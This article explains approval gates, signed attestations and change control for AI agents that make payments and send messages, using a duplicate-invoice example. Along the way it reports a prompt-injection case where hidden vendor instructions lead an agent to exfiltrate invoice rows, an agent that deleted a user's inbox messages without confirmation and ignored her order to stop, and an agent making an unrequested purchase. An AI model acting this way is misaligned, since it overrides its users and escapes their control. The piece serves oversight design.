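# Human approval, attestations and change control for high-risk uses of AI

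## What approvals, attestations and change control are

Human approval is a control under which an AI agent's proposed action takes effect only if a person with the authority to decide accepts it. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending an email or releasing a payment. The control is meant for high-risk actions, which are hard or impossible to undo or affect people outside the organisation. Typical examples are supplier payments, credit decisions and letters to customers.

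In practice, the control has three parts. An approval gate is the point at which software holds a proposed action until an authorised reviewer accepts or rejects it. An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that something specific is true, such as "I checked this against the source". It records who is accountable for the action and on what basis. Change control is how an organisation decides which changes to a system need testing and fresh approval before they take effect, which determines how long the existing permission to run the system remains valid.

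AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes how an approval gate works. The software pauses the operation before it runs and shows the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. If nobody answers within a set time, the request goes to someone else or the software applies a safe default, typically blocking the operation. A log records the reviewer's identity, the decision, and the times of the request and response.

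Such a log entry is weaker than an attestation. It shows that a named person pressed "accept" at 10:42, but not whether she had compared the bank account with the supplier's file. Only she can state that, and she does so in the attestation.

### Approving an action and approving a deployment

People use "approval" for two different permissions, which causes much confusion. An action approval permits one specific action, such as sending a particular email or making a particular payment. A deployment approval permits running a system in a stated configuration for a stated use.

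Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, draw much the same line. At the level of the single action, they write, the question is "Should this action proceed, now?", and the operator's control software answers it in real time. At the level of the deployment the question is what the agent may do, how autonomously, in what context and under what containment. Their description of a deployment includes at least the following:

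- the model and its version
- the harness (the software that runs the model and applies the organisation's policies to it)
- the tools the agent can call
- its credentials and roles
- the environment it runs in
- the accountable owner
- the time at which this configuration was in force

The list is long because an approval that names only the product leaves out most of what determines the risk. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

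An action approval expires with the action, but a deployment approval covers thousands of actions that nobody has seen yet, so it needs an end date and a list of events that end it sooner. The document that Hsu and colleagues propose includes both, along with the signatures of the owner and the issuer. Changes that would ordinarily void it include a new area of use, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and any change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. The proposal is a working draft and does not bind any bank. For now, each firm largely writes its own form. Hsu and colleagues say that no published standard yet sets out how to state what a deployed agent may do, and that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

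Neither permission can replace the other. An agent can have ten thousand payments accepted without anyone having tested how it behaves when an invoice contains hidden instructions. Even after thorough testing, it can still propose paying a supplier a sum the company does not owe.

They depend on each other, though. Suppose the owner approved the deployment on the condition that a person checks every payment. Hsu and colleagues would look in the approval log for signs that the condition holds, such as reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If the log showed reflexive acceptance, they would reclassify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help only when it meets uncertainty or a defined hazard, regardless of its settings. The deployment approval would then no longer match how the system operates, even though nobody had changed the software.

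A standing rule lies between the two permissions. It is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a whole kind of action. AWS points out that with a standing permission, a person exercises judgement when granting it rather than when the action happens. It advises tying each grant to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource.

### Where the three devices come from

Dual authorisation requires two people to accept an action. It is common in banking, where staff also call it maker-checker or four eyes. *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft by the Basle Committee, the international committee of banking supervisors, explains why it is used. Supervisors who reviewed major banking losses typically found that a failure to separate duties was one of the main causes. A person who runs both the trading desk and the office that settles its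 trades has access to valuable assets and can falsify the records that would reveal a loss. The committee lists duties that are dangerous for one person to combine, starting with approving a disbursement and making it. It also recommends requiring approval for transactions above set limits, so that a manager knows about them and accountability is easier to establish. The final version, the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), was published that September and remains current.

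The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Four eyes* says that nobody's ordinary job should let them both make a false or mistaken entry and hide it. The term "four-eyes" is used loosely. In the Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, it covers segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures, and a firm can have some of these without requiring two people to approve the same payment. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST, uses the stricter meaning in its dual authorisation control, which requires approval from two authorised individuals. NIST says the control is meant to reduce the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the duty so that the pair have less chance to collude.

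Signed certifications entered American company reporting on a large scale after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), the securities regulator's rule implementing the Act, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify every quarterly and annual report. Both must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They must also accept responsibility for the company's disclosure controls and state that they evaluated them within the 90 days before filing. The practical aim is to make it hard for an officer to claim later that they never read the report or weren't responsible for the controls.

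The last item in the certification requires the officers to indicate whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation. The drafters evidently saw that a signature based on a check loses value once the thing checked has changed, which is the idea behind change control.

Change control comes from engineering. Manufacturers review new parts and processes before putting them into production, and software teams do the same with new code, because a change that looks harmless can break something elsewhere. NIST asks organisations to analyse a change before they make it and, in a stricter version of the control, to do so in a separate test environment, looking for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility and malice. After the change, they verify that the affected controls still work. For components the organisation selects, two qualified people must approve and implement the change, and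 both are accountable for it.

### Why an agent's mistakes are a different problem

These devices were built against fraud by one person, denial of responsibility and untested change. An agent's plausible mistake is none of the three.

Dual authorisation protects against theft because a thief needs an accomplice, and most colleagues will refuse. It gives some protection even when the second signer is not especially attentive, because the thief cannot count on that and risks exposure by trying. Deterrence does not work on an AI agent that has misread an invoice, so the second signature protects the company only if the second signer finds the mistake.

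Older controls were meant to catch honest errors as well as fraud. The Basle Committee lists errors beside fraud and misappropriation among the things that internal control historically existed to reduce, and the Association of Corporate Treasurers extends the four-eyes principle to accidental acts. But these controls were designed for human clerks, and supervisors have a fair idea of where clerks go wrong. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that this knowledge transfers poorly to AI. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, make more of them when tired, and often admit when they don't know something. Language models, they write, make mistakes at seemingly random points and with the same confidence as when they are right. Reviewers of a model's output therefore lack the cues they would use to decide which of a clerk's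 work needs a closer look.

Their essay offers no measurements and describes the models of January 2025. They concede that some of the strangeness is more human than it first appears, and that some familiar checks will still help. Their examples are mostly absurd errors that any reviewer would stop, such as cabbages that eat goats. The costly errors in a payment queue are more likely to look ordinary, with a real supplier, a sensible amount, a tidy explanation and one wrong fact. A better model would make fewer of these errors, but there is no obvious reason why the rest would be easier to see.

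Attestations and change control also have gaps. A signer who missed a mistake can truthfully attest that she knew of none. Change control depends on somebody noticing the change, but Hsu and colleagues warn that an agent's risk can shift when its model, tools or surroundings change without any explicit decision by the institution.

### One payment, from proposal to release

The running example is a company that uses an agent to propose 10,000 supplier payments a month and to write to each supplier about its payment. Of these payments, 0.5%, or 50 a month, are materially wrong, and each wrong payment costs the company $20,000 if it goes out. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

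Without any check the company loses 50 × $20,000, or $1 million a month. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of materially wrong proposals that reviewers stop. The monthly loss that remains is then

$1,000,000 × (1 − *c*)

so a catch rate of 90% leaves $100,000 and a catch rate of 50% leaves half a million. The same figures also show why the job is hard. A reviewer who accepts every payment unread makes the right decision 199 times out of 200. Over twenty working days the queue brings about 500 payments a day, two or three of them wrong, and a reviewer who spends one minute on each needs more than eight hours.

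In one of the fifty, a supplier has sent the same $20,000 invoice twice, the second time under a new number, and the company has already paid the first.

1. Before the agent handles any invoice, the head of accounts payable signs the deployment approval as its accountable owner. It names the model version, the tools, the payment limit and the gates that must be in place. (Hsu and colleagues would have the issuer of the document sign too.)

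2. The agent reads the second invoice, matches it to a genuine purchase order, proposes a payment of $20,000 and drafts an email to the supplier. Nobody signs at this point, and the draft is still harmless. In the classification that Hsu and colleagues use, a draft is fully reversible, a message to an outsider is hard to reverse, and a transfer of funds is irreversible.

3. The software holds both the payment and the email. An accounts clerk opens the payment, compares the supplier, amount and bank account with the invoice and the order, and signs an attestation that they match.

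4. A finance manager reviews the same payment and signs to release it. The company now has dual authorisation. Had it counted the agent as the "maker" and the clerk as the "checker", it would have had only one person's approval, which falls short of the two that NIST requires.

5. The payment leaves the bank. The email is still on hold, because permission to pay is not permission to write to the supplier. A third employee checks the text against the payment record, signs, and the software sends it.

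That makes four signatures, one for the deployment and three for the actions. If the company treats every payment this way, its staff sign 30,000 times a month.

All four may be genuine, and the records show exactly who approved the payment, but the money is gone. The clerk compared the payment with the invoice and the order, and they matched. The payment history would have exposed the duplicate, but her attestation didn't require her to open it. The manager saw a complete file with the clerk's name on it.

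Suppose the company moves the agent to a new model version the following month. The signatures on past payments remain valid because each covered a single completed action. But the head of accounts payable approved a configuration that the company no longer runs, so somebody has to decide whether that approval still applies.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on three things: which actions the company holds for approval and what exactly its people sign for; whether the reviewers catch the wrong payments; and what happens to the approval when the model changes.

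## Choosing which actions wait for approval, and holding them

The payment company's staff sign 30,000 times a month because the company holds every action for approval. AWS advises against this because routing every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. The company therefore has to choose which actions need approval, and that choice is part of the deployment approval. Below, "approval" means approval of a single action unless the text says otherwise.

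### Sorting actions by reversibility

In a September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues propose the Agent Reliability Profile, a signed statement of what one deployed agent may do and under which controls. It sorts actions into twelve classes.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policy | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
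| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, draft filings | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 External communication | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Bounded transaction | Place a hold, block a card | Partially reversible |
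| A9 Move funds | Wire release, settlement | Irreversible |
| A10 Regulatory filing | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying |

A draft is A3, but its class changes when it takes effect. An email to a supplier is A3 while it sits in the drafts folder and A7 once it is sent, even if the text is the same. A payment instruction becomes A9 on release, and a report to a regulator becomes A10 on filing. The natural place for an approval gate is therefore the moment of sending, paying or filing. Until then, the agent can produce any number of drafts, and a bad one wastes only the time someone spends reading it.

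The scale mixes reversibility with consequence, so a card block (partially reversible) ranks above an email (hard to reverse). It also ignores the size of an action, so a $40 refund and a $4 million wire both fall in A9. The class doesn't show how sensitive the data is, either. Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous read-only agent below a copilot that drafts a wire for one-click approval, but they add that access to sensitive data can materially raise the read-only agent's risk. They record such factors alongside the class.

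AWS deals with part of this by considering both the kind of action and signals about the request, such as its frequency, time of day, source location and recent anomalies. Its baseline lets read-only operations run, requires one reviewer to approve low-risk writes, and applies stricter approval to financial transactions, data deletion and external communications, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final classification. A language model that has read the same untrusted invoice as the agent could be manipulated into marking the payment as low-risk.

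Any scheme that sorts actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an external auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all in order, but the email is forbidden because of the copying several steps earlier. A gate at A7 would hold this email, but the class alone gives the reviewer no reason to refuse it.

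### What the AI laboratories require

An organisation doesn't make this choice entirely by itself, because the companies that supply its models attach conditions to their use.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on human review. The current version takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk. It covers recommendations in eleven areas, which are legal matters, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence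 where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the affected individual must be told that AI was involved.

Where the law permits, this policy lets some wholly favourable decisions go ahead without review, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Partial approvals still need review. Loan approvals aren't on the list of exemptions, so they need review just as refusals do. The policy also exempts business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual, and actions that carry out a decision a person has already made.

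OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other consequential interests, and the areas named include financial activities and credit. This wording fits agents better because it covers submitting something as well as recommending it. But the policies don't define an adequate review, and they require a licensed professional only where an AI tool gives others tailored advice that needs a licence.

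Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the loosest rule. It bars automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights "without human supervision" in high-risk domains such as employment, finance and housing. Supervision could mean watching a dashboard without reviewing individual cases, and the rule doesn't cover favourable decisions.

All three policies protect people from decisions made about them. A duplicate payment to a supplier mainly harms the company that makes it, and seems to count as an ordinary business operation under Anthropic's policy. A company that held actions for approval only when its AI provider required it might well send a second $20,000 payment unchecked.

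The laboratories also build confirmations into their own agents, and the way they sort actions resembles the action classes. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the January 2025 safety document for an early agent that used a web browser, describes how Operator asks the user to confirm actions such as making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. OpenAI sorted the actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily the user could reverse it, and barred Operator from buying or selling stocks. OpenAI says its later ChatGPT agent pauses for clarification or confirmation "when needed". AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's agent mode asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers.

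OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build on its models, advises them to keep a human in the loop for high-impact actions but leaves them to decide which actions those are. In consumer products, the user who set the task confirms the action, while companies usually want someone else to do it. AWS therefore offers a simple yes-or-no confirmation when the user is also the approver, and a separate workflow when the reviewer has a distinct role.

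### When a review is worth its cost

Beyond what suppliers and the law require, the choice is a matter of cost. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is materially wrong, *L* the loss if it takes effect, *c* the catch rate and *k* the cost of the review. A review pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. In the running example, *p* is 0.5% and *L* is $20,000, so each unreviewed payment has an expected loss of $100. A review is therefore worth $13.60 at a catch rate of 13.6% and $60 at a catch rate of 60%. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute review costs $1, which is less than it is worth at either rate.

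Time is not the only cost, though. A held payment arrives later, and reviewers sometimes reject payments that were correct. Let *d* be the average cost of delay, *r* the share of correct actions that reviewers wrongly reject, and *w* the cost of each wrong rejection. The condition becomes

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *w*

Suppose that delay costs the company $2 a payment, and that reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct payments, at a cost of $50 each in late fees and phone calls. The right side then comes to about $4, so review is still worthwhile for a $20,000 payment but not for small ones. If the loss from an error equals the amount paid and errors are equally common at every size, a review that catches 60% of errors breaks even at about $1,300, and one that catches 13.6% breaks even at about $5,900. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to review fewer payments or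 to improve the reviewing. Many organisations make the mistake of responding to a missed error by adding more items to the queue.

Individual payments can also differ widely from the average. Suppose one payment in twenty is wrong when the supplier's bank details have just changed. The expected loss is then $1,000, and a review that catches 60% of errors is worth $600. For a monthly rent payment to the same landlord, with an error chance of one in ten thousand, the same review is worth $1.20 and costs $4. Request-level signals of the kind AWS recommends help distinguish these cases.

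The formula leaves out one reason to review fewer actions and one reason to review more. First, it treats the catch rate as fixed, but AWS's warning about rubber stamps implies that each item added to the queue leaves less attention for the others, so the added burden is greater than the minute the review takes. Second, a firm can easily set *L* too low when the harm falls on somebody else. When a lender wrongly refuses a good applicant, it loses a modest profit but the applicant may lose a house, so a lender that counted only its own loss would review too few refusals. This is a good argument for outside rules like Anthropic's, which don't depend on the firm's calculations.

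Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve each one. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud systems that accept or decline a payment within milliseconds. People set the limits for these systems beforehand, and the software blocks anything outside them.

Longer tasks raise the related question of how often to ask. Zhou and colleagues modelled in 2026 when users should confirm an agent's progress, as Hossain and colleagues note. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose each step goes wrong with chance *q*, every step after the mistake is wasted at a cost of *s*, and a confirmation costs *k* and always finds the mistake. Asking every *m* steps costs *k*/*m* per step in confirmations and about *q* × *s* × *m*/2 in wasted work. The total is lowest when

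*m* = √(2*k* / (*q* × *s*))

With *q* at 2% and both costs at $1, the best interval is ten steps. If mistakes become four times as common, the interval falls to five steps. The calculation suits work that the agent can throw away and redo, such as a long reconciliation. It doesn't apply to a payment in the middle of the task, which the company has to judge by the earlier rule before the money is sent.

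### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a gate

The easiest way to make an agent ask first is to tell it to, but the agent may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirmation and didn't stop when she told it to.

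The instruction failed because it reached the model only as text, along with the task and whatever else the agent had read. The model then produced its next step, and if that step was a deletion, the surrounding software carried it out. Such an instruction makes the model more likely to ask before deleting, but doesn't prevent a deletion if nobody has answered. Her order to stop had the same weakness, since it was also a message that the model had to act on. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on the model.

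Training a model to ask for confirmation is probably more dependable than telling it to in a prompt, but both rely on the model to comply. OpenAI described its Operator safeguard as "encouraging the model to adhere" to a policy of human involvement. The policy was meant to cover purchases, but AARP recalls a *Washington Post* columnist's report that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

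An approval gate works from outside the model. The agent can propose a payment but cannot make one, and separate software with the necessary credentials waits for a person's answer. Yan notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has allow, ask and deny rules that the application enforces, and that OpenAI's Codex combines approval modes with fixed policies and an operating-system sandbox, which limits what the program can access. For shared platforms on which many teams build agents, Hsu and colleagues want forbidden classes of action "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy". Anthropic similarly requires that, where its models control equipment that could injure someone, limits on speed, force or temperature come from the equipment or from a controller independent of the model's output.

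A company can test whether only the prompt makes its agent wait for approval. It can delete that instruction, ask the agent to pay a test supplier, and check whether the payment goes through without approval.

### From proposal to release

A gate takes an action through seven steps: propose, hold, show, decide, compare, release and log. We can follow the duplicate invoice from the running example through these steps again, this time focusing on the software.

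Suppose an agent proposes a payment of $20,000 to a named account, and the software holds it. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the workflow stops and issues a token, which is a one-off reference to the paused step. An approval application receives the token, shows the request to a reviewer, and returns the token with the reviewer's yes or no. The application holds the credentials needed to return the token, so the reviewer never operates the workflow directly. The agent has no part in the exchange.

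What the application should show is harder to settle. AWS wants the full context stored before the request goes out, with the key factors highlighted so that the reviewer needn't wade through raw logs. Hossain and colleagues have four principles:

- quote the user's original restriction word for word
- show the exact tool, item and recipient, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description
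- state the combined consequence of this action and the earlier ones in a single statement
- link that statement to the events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing

In a test of the idea, 80 unpaid volunteers each decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four screens. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the call reduced that to 43.3%, and adding the original restriction and a full log in time order reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence, and people who saw it approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

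Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. A further gain from organising those facts is plausible but unproven. After adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Organising the facts didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the fourth screen.

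In the running example, those rates would favour the fuller screen by a wide margin. The catch rate rises from 45% to about 76%, which is worth roughly $31 a payment. The median decision takes 17 seconds longer, which costs about 28 cents, and the extra wrong rejections cost about $3. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, compared with one in 200 for the clerk, so we should not expect her to match their catch rates. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. For her, the useful consequence statement would be something like "the company has already paid this supplier $20,000 against this purchase order".

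The reviewer can then accept, reject or edit the payment. An edited payment is a new proposal, so any approval that a colleague gave to the old one should lapse. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects a sentence in an email has approved the corrected text, and the agent must not change it afterwards.

If the reviewer doesn't answer within the time limit, the system usually blocks the action, but whether that is safe depends on what the action is. An unpaid invoice can usually wait a day, but blocking a regulatory filing could make the company miss a statutory deadline. The company should pass a request like that to a second reviewer while there is still time to read it.

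Before release, the software compares the approved action with the one about to run, because research cited by Hossain and colleagues shows that the two can differ. European payment law offers a good model in dynamic linking. When a customer authorises a remote electronic payment, the authorisation covers a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. A gate for an agent can work the same way, checking whichever fields matter for the action. For a payment, those include the account and currency. For an email, they are the recipients, the text and the contents of any attachment, since a file name such as "report.csv" doesn't show what data the file contains.

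Choosing which fields must match the approved request takes some judgement. If the match is too loose, the approval covers things the approver never saw. If it includes a timestamp that changes every second, every approval fails and people learn to click twice. Facts outside the payment can also change. For example, a colleague may have paid the same invoice by hand while the request sat in the queue. An approval should expire after a while, and the software should check again that the invoice is still open before paying it.

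Hsu and colleagues allow for gates at the level of the single action, the checkpoint or the batch. Approving a batch saves clicks, but with an error rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 payments has a 39% chance of containing at least one wrong payment, and an expected loss of $10,000. The approval has to cover every payee and amount on the list, because the batch total stays the same if two suppliers' amounts are swapped. The reviewer also needs a way to remove one payment without rejecting the other 99, or she will be reluctant to reject anything.

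If everything matches, the software releases the payment only once. If the comparison fails, the proposal goes back to the hold step as a new request. The log should then contain the action as approved and as executed, along with what the screen showed the approver. AWS recommends joining the approval application's record to the agent's own trace, because neither is complete alone.

All of this makes sure that the company pays exactly what its clerk approved, but not that she was right to approve it. Dynamic linking would let the duplicate invoice through, because its payee and amount are correct.

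### Standing rules

The company can set a standing rule for actions that aren't worth reviewing each time. It only decides in advance if the rule is "allow" or "never", though, and most people in Yan's user study chose "ask".

An "allow" rule should be narrow, such as "Pay this landlord up to $3,000 a month into this account." "Pay suppliers" is what AWS calls a wildcard grant, which removes human oversight from a whole class of operations, and AWS says nobody should issue one. AWS also advises making every grant revocable, and either excluding higher-risk operations or reconfirming them at set intervals. A limit on each payment also needs a limit on the running total, since ten payments of $2,900 can do as much damage as one of $29,000.

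The system also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. This is easy when an agent has one tool called "release payment", but harder for general-purpose agents, which may find tools from many suppliers while they work, under names that don't reveal what they do. In Yan's prototype, which sits between the agent and its tools, a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs and labels its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. The user's rules apply to these labels. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. If a rule is missing or a label is invalid, the action goes to a person.

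Three people independently labelled 120 tools to test it. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to measure its accuracy. The model got the main action right for 90% of those 100 tools, and the complete set of action labels right for 69%. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each category of action. The prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category, and stopped 4% of the tools outside it.

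Sending the model's less confident labels to a person barely helped. The share of blocked tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. Most mistakes were in confident labels, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Some labels also changed between runs. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five received different action labels, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

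The 14% is a share of tools, not actions, and Yan chose the set to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, so it may overstate what an ordinary collection of tools would produce. But Yan tested only honest descriptions, and a supplier could write a misleading one to disguise a tool. The prototype also labels what a tool can do in general without looking at the particular call, so it can't tell a $40 payment from a $40,000 one. Yan concludes that the prototype isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself, which fits AWS's advice to leave the final classification to fixed rules.

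The payment company can avoid most of the problem because its agent needs perhaps half a dozen tools. Someone who knows what each tool does can label them by hand in an afternoon, but she needs to be told about any tool added later.

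## What the signer attests to

The approval gate can show that the company paid exactly what its clerk accepted. To learn what she vouched for, an investigator has to read the statement she signed. If it is just "reviewed and approved", the investigator will learn little.

### The fields of an attestation

A useful attestation states who signed and with what authority, exactly what she signed, what her signature means, what evidence she examined, any exceptions, when she signed, and when the approval expires. The table shows a weak and a strong attestation for the duplicate invoice in the running example, with invented names and numbers.

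| Field | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Signer and authority | J. Pell | Joan Pell, accounts clerk, may approve supplier payments up to $25,000 |
| Object | Harrow Supplies, $20,000 | Payment request 48213, version 2: $20,000 to Harrow Supplies, account ending 4471, for invoice H-0932 |
| Meaning | Reviewed and approved | "I compared this payment with the records listed and approve its release" |
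| Evidence examined | Blank | Invoice, purchase order, supplier file, all payments to Harrow in the past 12 months |
| Exceptions | Blank | "I did not confirm that the goods arrived" |
| Time | 14 March | 14 March, 10:42 |
| Expiry | Blank | 18:00 the same day, or any change to the request |

Suppose the duplicate goes out anyway and the company investigates. It can establish from the weak version that Pell accepted a $20,000 payment to Harrow on 14 March. She can truthfully say that she reviewed the payment, because "reviewed" could describe a glance at the amount or half an hour with the ledger.

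The strong version gives the investigator something to compare with the system's log. If Pell never opened the payment history, her statement is false. If she opened it and overlooked the earlier payment, she made an honest mistake, perhaps because the screen made the entry hard to see. If the history left out a payment made by another subsidiary, her statement is true and the company's records are at fault. Each finding calls for a different remedy, and the investigator can't tell which one applies from the words "reviewed and approved" alone.

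The strong wording may also prevent the loss, since Pell has to open the payment history to sign honestly.

The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, is a good model for some of these fields. It applies to records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, for example from drug manufacturers, so it doesn't bind a company paying its suppliers. Its current *Signature manifestations* section, published in the government's online eCFR, requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". Any readable copy, including a printout, must show the same information. If a chemist signs a test report as its author, a colleague as its reviewer and a manager as its approver, a reader can tell what each of them did.

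The rule also requires a link between signature and record so that nobody can remove the signature (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). Software can help provide this link with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. If Pell's signature covers the hash of request 48213, the software can detect a mismatch when a colleague attaches the signature to another request or raises the amount. The hash proves only that this is the file she signed, so it would not reveal that an invoice in the file was false.

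The FDA requires a signature to show its meaning, and the single word "approval" is enough. The rule does not require a record of the evidence behind the signature, so a company that wants to know what its reviewers looked at has to add a field for it.

A deployment approval has the same fields, but the signer approves a configuration, and the exceptions matter more because the approval covers future actions. Hsu and colleagues propose a form with one section for everything outside the claim and another for open findings, exceptions and risks that the institution has accepted. In one of their examples, the approval for an agent that sorts financial-crime alerts covers two patterns of suspicious transactions and excludes others, including terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. It lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first.

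Even with strong wording, Pell will soon be attesting to searches she never made if the software fills in every field and she only clicks "sign". The software can safely fill in the request number, the account and the time, because it already has that data. It shouldn't fill in what she examined unless it recorded her examining it.

### Certifying work that other people did

Unlike Pell, who can open the invoice herself, a chief financial officer who signs the company's accounts can't open every invoice behind them and has to rely on other people's work.

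The executive certification under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits some of the officer's statements to what the officer knows. In Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, the statements about the report's accuracy begin "Based on my knowledge", but the officer's statement that he has reviewed the report has no such limit.

Even the unqualified part of the certification is demanding. *Please Sign Here*, FindLaw's guide for executives, interprets "reviewed" to mean that the officer has read and understood the entire filing and can give a basis for believing each statement in it. Ropes & Gray (2002), a law firm summarising the new rules, noted that nobody may sign these certifications for an officer by power of attorney, and that companies must keep the signed originals for five years.

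Knowledge also matters for punishment. Under section 906 of the Act, which requires a separate certification, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that falls short of the legal standard faces criminal sanctions, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002) explained. This protects an officer whose staff hid a fraud from her, but it could also give her a reason not to ask questions. The duty to evaluate disclosure controls discourages such avoidance. Those controls are meant to ensure that the company records, processes and summarises the information it must report, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a summary by Congress's audit office. An officer who has arranged not to be told about problems will therefore struggle to certify that the controls are effective.

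A signer can base the certificate on sub-certifications, which are signed statements from the managers below, who may in turn collect their own from the people below them. In the payment company, Pell signs for each payment. The finance manager signs a monthly statement that her department checked its payments, and the head of accounts payable signs for all departments. The chief financial officer relies on this last statement when certifying the accounts.

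The chain is useful if each person adds something she knows first-hand. The finance manager might know that two clerks were away for a week and that temporary staff covered for them. The later signatures add no assurance when each person relies only on the signature below hers. Four people have then signed, but only Pell looked at any invoices, and if she skipped the payment history, nobody checked it. Exceptions also tend to be dropped as the attestation moves up the chain. "I did not confirm that the goods arrived" can easily become "all payments reviewed" one level higher, and the chief financial officer never learns that nobody checks deliveries.

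A manager can add a check by re-examining a sample, but a small sample proves little when errors are rare. Suppose Pell and her colleagues stop half of the month's 50 wrong payments, so that 25 go out among roughly 10,000. A manager who rechecks 50 released payments at random has about a 12% chance of picking at least one wrong one. Rechecking 300 raises that chance to about 53%, and she still has to recognise the error. Her certificate should therefore give the sample size.

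### Tests, settings and say-so

The person who signs a deployment approval relies on even more mixed evidence, including tests, policy documents and what colleagues told her. Once the form is filled in, all of it can look equally reliable. Hsu and colleagues therefore want a label on every material field to show where the information came from. The examples here apply their five labels to the payment company.

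| Label | Where the information came from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | A test | The gate blocked all 200 test payments that lacked an approval |
| Configuration-derived | Settings of the running system | The agent's credentials don't let it release payments |
| Document-derived | A signed document of the institution | Company policy requires a clerk to check every payment |
| Owner-attested | The word of a named owner | Clerks open the payment history before approving |
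| Absent | Nothing | Whether the agent notices duplicate invoices |

These labels expose contradictions that a single signature would hide. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy limits it to reading data but whose credentials let it write. A form based on the policy alone would describe a harmless agent. Their form would record the conflict, and a test would then establish what the agent can really do.

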